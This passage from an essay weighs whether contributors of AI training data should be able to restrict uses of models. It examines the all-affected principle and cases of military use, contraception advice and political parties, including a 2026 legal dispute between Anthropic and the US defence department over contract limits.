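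The principle gives contributors less say than they might hope, because it supports anyone whose interests are at stake, whether or not they supplied data. On one common reading, it gives people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. A family living where a drone is flying would then have a far stronger claim than a player in Utrecht whose scans helped to steer it. Fung and Gray describe Jennifer Rubenstein's argument that people a decision doesn't affect should have no influence over it, which could exclude a novelist who only read about a military contract in the newspaper.

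The novelist could reply that being deeply upset by the news is a way of being affected. But Lagerspetz (2015) points out in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that if distress at what others do were enough, a religious fundamentalist could claim a say over the neighbours' sex lives. Philosophers call such wishes "nosy" preferences. The novelist's case is closer to the fundamentalist's, but a labeller who marked the vehicles that a weapon now targets has more than a nosy preference, because the labeller took part.

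Fung and Gray also report an argument that suits contributors better. Laura Valentini lived in Britain during the Brexit referendum but could not vote because she was not a citizen. She thinks she was entitled to some influence because she was contributing to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country, not because the result affected her. Data labellers could make the same argument about a model, since they knowingly worked on a joint product. The argument is harder to apply to people whose web pages a developer copied without telling them, because they never joined any arrangement. Valentini also thinks decision makers should almost always take the interests of affected people into account.

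It is hard to work out who a decision affects. Suppose a developer has only enough staff to serve either an army or a hospital chain. If it chooses the army, the hospital's patients miss out on its services, so the choice affects them too. The philosopher Robert Goodin follows this reasoning and concludes that, ideally, virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything, though he accepts that this is impractical. Lagerspetz objects that the principle of giving a say to everyone affected then can't show where to draw the line between those who get a say and those who don't, which is what people wanted it for.

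Goodin also thinks that giving votes to unaffected people does no harm, since they would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz tests this with a decision that affects 1,000 people, on which another million can also vote. If the million voted at random, one side would typically get around 1,000 more of their votes than the other, so the 1,000 affected people would lose about one time in six even if they all agreed. If 1% of the million voted against the affected people out of disapproval, they would outnumber them ten to one. A model's users could be outvoted in the same way if many contributors voted on what users may ask it.

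Some philosophers therefore use the principle only as a warning sign. If a decision badly affects people who had no influence over it, something may be wrong, and whoever decides should at least examine the effects on them. Joseph Carens goes further, arguing in the case of immigration that what a state decides matters more than who takes part in the decision. For contributors, that means looking at particular conflicts between their wishes and other people's interests.

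### A pacifist and an army

A pacifist contributor can point out that democracies have long accommodated conscientious objectors, and that many countries with conscription excuse them even in wartime. An army that can do without a pacifist's service can surely do without their photographs as training data. The contributor may also distrust governments' judgement about war, with some historical justification, especially since a later apology can't help the people killed.

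The government can answer that voters elected it to decide on defence and can remove it, whereas nobody elected the contributors. Its citizens' lives may also depend on the decision. A country under invasion would find it hard to accept that photographers abroad could switch off its navigation software. An exemption for conscientious objectors excuses the objector without disarming anyone else, so the comparison supports leaving the pacifist's photographs out of the training data, but not barring the army from using the model.

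A dispute in 2026 between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how a state may react when a supplier sets limits. Anthropic set these limits, and nobody consulted the people whose writing had trained its model, Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for defence work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

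In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on mass domestic surveillance and on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic's representatives that the department had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power over" it, and gave them three days to agree. In Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he refused the demand, arguing that today's models are too unreliable for such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values.

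On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He declared it a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that an enemy might sabotage, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

The lawyer Joel Thayer makes a practical argument for the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Commanders need to know that their software will work tomorrow. The court in California, however, found little evidence of such a danger in this case. Anthropic's two limits existed only as written terms, and the company could not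 alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, or see what the Pentagon asked it.

On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, but stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic over a separate exclusion under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinions. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever, and that the law covers even well-meant interference. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

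On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it agrees, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems.

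Neither ruling obliges the Pentagon to accept a supplier's limits. A developer that insisted on its contributors' objections as contract terms would probably lose the contract. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Meta had already exempted American defence agencies from Llama's ban on military use. Hegseth's remark about other suppliers also weakens the accusation of a veto, since one company's refusal doesn't decide how a country fights if its military can buy from another. Refusal would come close to a veto only if every capable supplier refused.

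A pacifist contributor would have gained little from Anthropic's two limits, because they still allowed most military work. The complaint that nobody elected the people setting the limits applies at least as well to contributors as to a company's executives.

### A doctor and contraception advice

Suppose a Catholic doctor has spent years writing articles about fertility for a public website. The doctor then learns that a health chatbot trained on the articles advises people about contraception, which the doctor believes is gravely wrong. The doctor wants the articles not to be used against this belief, but doesn't ask anyone else to share it. Medical law often respects such refusals. Britain's Abortion Act, for example, lets staff with a conscientious objection refuse to take part in abortions, except in emergencies.

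The same law also shows the usual limits of such a right. In 2014 two Catholic midwives in Glasgow argued that it excused them from supervising colleagues who cared for abortion patients, but the UK Supreme Court held that it covered only hands-on participation. Someone who wrote a few articles in a training corpus is much less directly involved in a patient's care than a supervising midwife.

The people who ask the chatbot also have a lot at stake. Fung and Gray describe Mark Warren's view that self-development and self-determination are the interests that most deserve protection, and few decisions affect both as directly as whether to have a child. Some of those asking will be teenagers who are afraid to see the family doctor, or people who live hours from a clinic. Avoiding contraception would also make the chatbot's answers about epilepsy dangerously incomplete, because some epilepsy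 medicines make the contraceptive pill less effective.

Charities face a similar problem when donors decide what is good for strangers. Fung and Gray report that after the Gates Foundation put around $100 million into AIDS treatment in Botswana, AIDS deaths fell sharply but infant and maternal mortality rose. Some critics say this rise happened because the foundation's higher pay drew staff away from ordinary care. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich argue that the people who receive aid should influence how donors give it, even when the aid does no harm, because ignoring their views is disrespectful. A contributor who could decide which medical questions strangers may ask a model would show the same disrespect, and most other contributors would not have objected to the answers.

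A doctor who opposes contraception could reasonably ask a developer to leave their fertility articles out of its next model. Patients would lose almost nothing, since other people have written about fertility. But a ban on the model giving contraception advice would place the whole burden of the doctor's belief on people who don't share it.

### An author and an opposing party

Suppose an author who has campaigned against a political party for years finds that the party drafts its leaflets with a model trained on her books. Speechwriters can turn down a party they dislike, and she thinks she should be able to as well. Her objection may go beyond a difference of opinion if the party wants to take away the rights of people like her. When the band Die Höhner sued the NPD, German judges weighed the interests on both sides and found for the band.

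The party can reply that the leaflets contain its own ideas, which voters are entitled to read before they decide. It didn't ask for her sentences, and nobody reading the leaflets would connect them with her. A rule that helps her would also help her opponents. If any 20 authors could keep a party from using a model, every sizeable party would soon lose access, since each has at least 20 authors who strongly oppose it. Under majority voting, only the parties that most writers dislike would lose access, but writers don't represent the electorate well. Large parties could pay for an alternative, so the rule would hurt small parties most.

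As with the integrity right, the author's claim is much stronger if the party uses her voice or has the chatbot recite her work. Stopping that also leaves the party free to make its case in other words. An objection to an extremist party may deserve to succeed even if the party does neither. But somebody has to decide which parties are extremist, and a constitutional court is a safer judge than the party's opponents.

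### Which objections should count

One response to these conflicts is to let contributors' objections through only if they pass a test. Four tests seem worth trying.

A developer could count only objections to grave wrongs, but the result would depend on whose standards decide what is grave. If contributors judge by their own standards, the doctor's objection to contraception would count, and so would almost any objection that somebody feels strongly about. Under widely shared standards, an objection to the deliberate killing of civilians would count, but the doctor's would not.

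Another test is whether the objection rests on reasons others could accept. Lagerspetz cites the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's principle that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a rational discussion. The discussion is hypothetical, so no vote is needed. Worries about civilian deaths or unreliable weapons do well on this test, while an appeal to one religion's teaching does badly. That seems a little unfair to believers, because a Quaker and an atheist might want the same weapon banned and only the atheist's argument would pass.

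A stricter test would allow a restriction on use only if it caused no loss to third parties. Taken literally, this would block nearly every restriction, because any use that has customers benefits someone. The test would need an exception for trivial losses, but Lagerspetz points out that it is hard to rule out trivial harms and nosy preferences without telling people what their real interests are.

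The last test is whether *substitutes* are available, so that people who lose the model can get the same help elsewhere. The NPD had other songs to play, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Objections that change little are more likely to pass this test, and the result depends on who else has already objected. If five companies can supply an army, contributors to four of them could object in turn and pass, but contributors to the fifth would then fail with the same objection.

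| Test | Military use | Contraception advice | Use by an opposing party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave wrongs, by shared standards | Passes for attacks on civilians, fails for defence in general | Fails | Fails, unless the party threatens basic rights |
| Reasons others could accept | Passes for civilian deaths or unreliable weapons | Fails if the reason is religious | Fails if the reason is dislike of its views |
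| No serious loss to third parties | Fails if the army needs the model to protect people | Fails | Fails, unless the party is borrowing a person's voice or work |
| Substitutes available | Passes while other suppliers are willing | Passes for some users, fails for those with nowhere else to ask | Usually passes, less often for small parties |

The doctor's objection does worst and the pacifist's does best, provided the pacifist objects to particular uses and not to armies in general. But anybody could make the objections that do well on the first two tests. An attack on civilians is just as wrong whether or not the objector's photographs were in the training data, and the civilians have a better claim to be heard than any contributor. Contributing adds a reason not to be involved, which a developer can respect by leaving out the contributor's work.

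### A law that binds everyone

If the best objections don't depend on having contributed, a general law may address them better than a right for contributors. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. With this ban, Matulionyte's photographer, whose picture helped the police to identify a friend, would not have to prove that the picture was in the database or had harmed her honour. The ban would also apply if the company trained on other people's pictures instead, as developers often do when a contributor refuses.

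Laws also have a better claim to represent everyone than contributors' wishes do. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone who must obey a law should have a say in making it. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, treat this as one part of the all-affected principle and think the rest of that principle must supplement it. Unlike a vote among a model's contributors, a national election roughly satisfies the all-subjected principle.

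One reply is that law can lag behind technology, a point Amodei makes about surveillance. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The rules date from a time when nobody had the staff to do that for a whole population. A limit in a developer's contract can take effect much sooner than an act of Congress.

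A more serious problem for the pacifist is that the law may permit the use they object to. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Kutz's engineer, whose control modules might end up in land mines, would have welcomed the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines. But the United States never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left it for a serious reason, their fear of Russia. A contributor who disagrees can campaign and vote but may still lose.

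Some contributors can't vote in American elections. De Hingh opposes an American war against Iran but lives in the Netherlands. Iranians have far more at stake in that war and can't vote in the United States either. A Latin American friend suggested to Dahl that people there should vote in American elections because the results affect them so much, and Dahl took the idea half seriously. According to Fung and Gray, Anna Stilz argues that even a worldwide vote would not protect a small group that everyone else outvotes. People against whom a weapon or surveillance system is used therefore need rights that no majority can take away.

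A general law on who may use a model is least suited to political speech, because the parties already in parliament would write it. A narrower law against faking a person's voice or endorsement would protect the author without letting legislators decide who may use a model for political speech.

Contract limits could cover some of the gaps until legislators act, as Anthropic's two limits did while the Pentagon accepted them. But a government can use the law against such limits. Before the break, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the limits.
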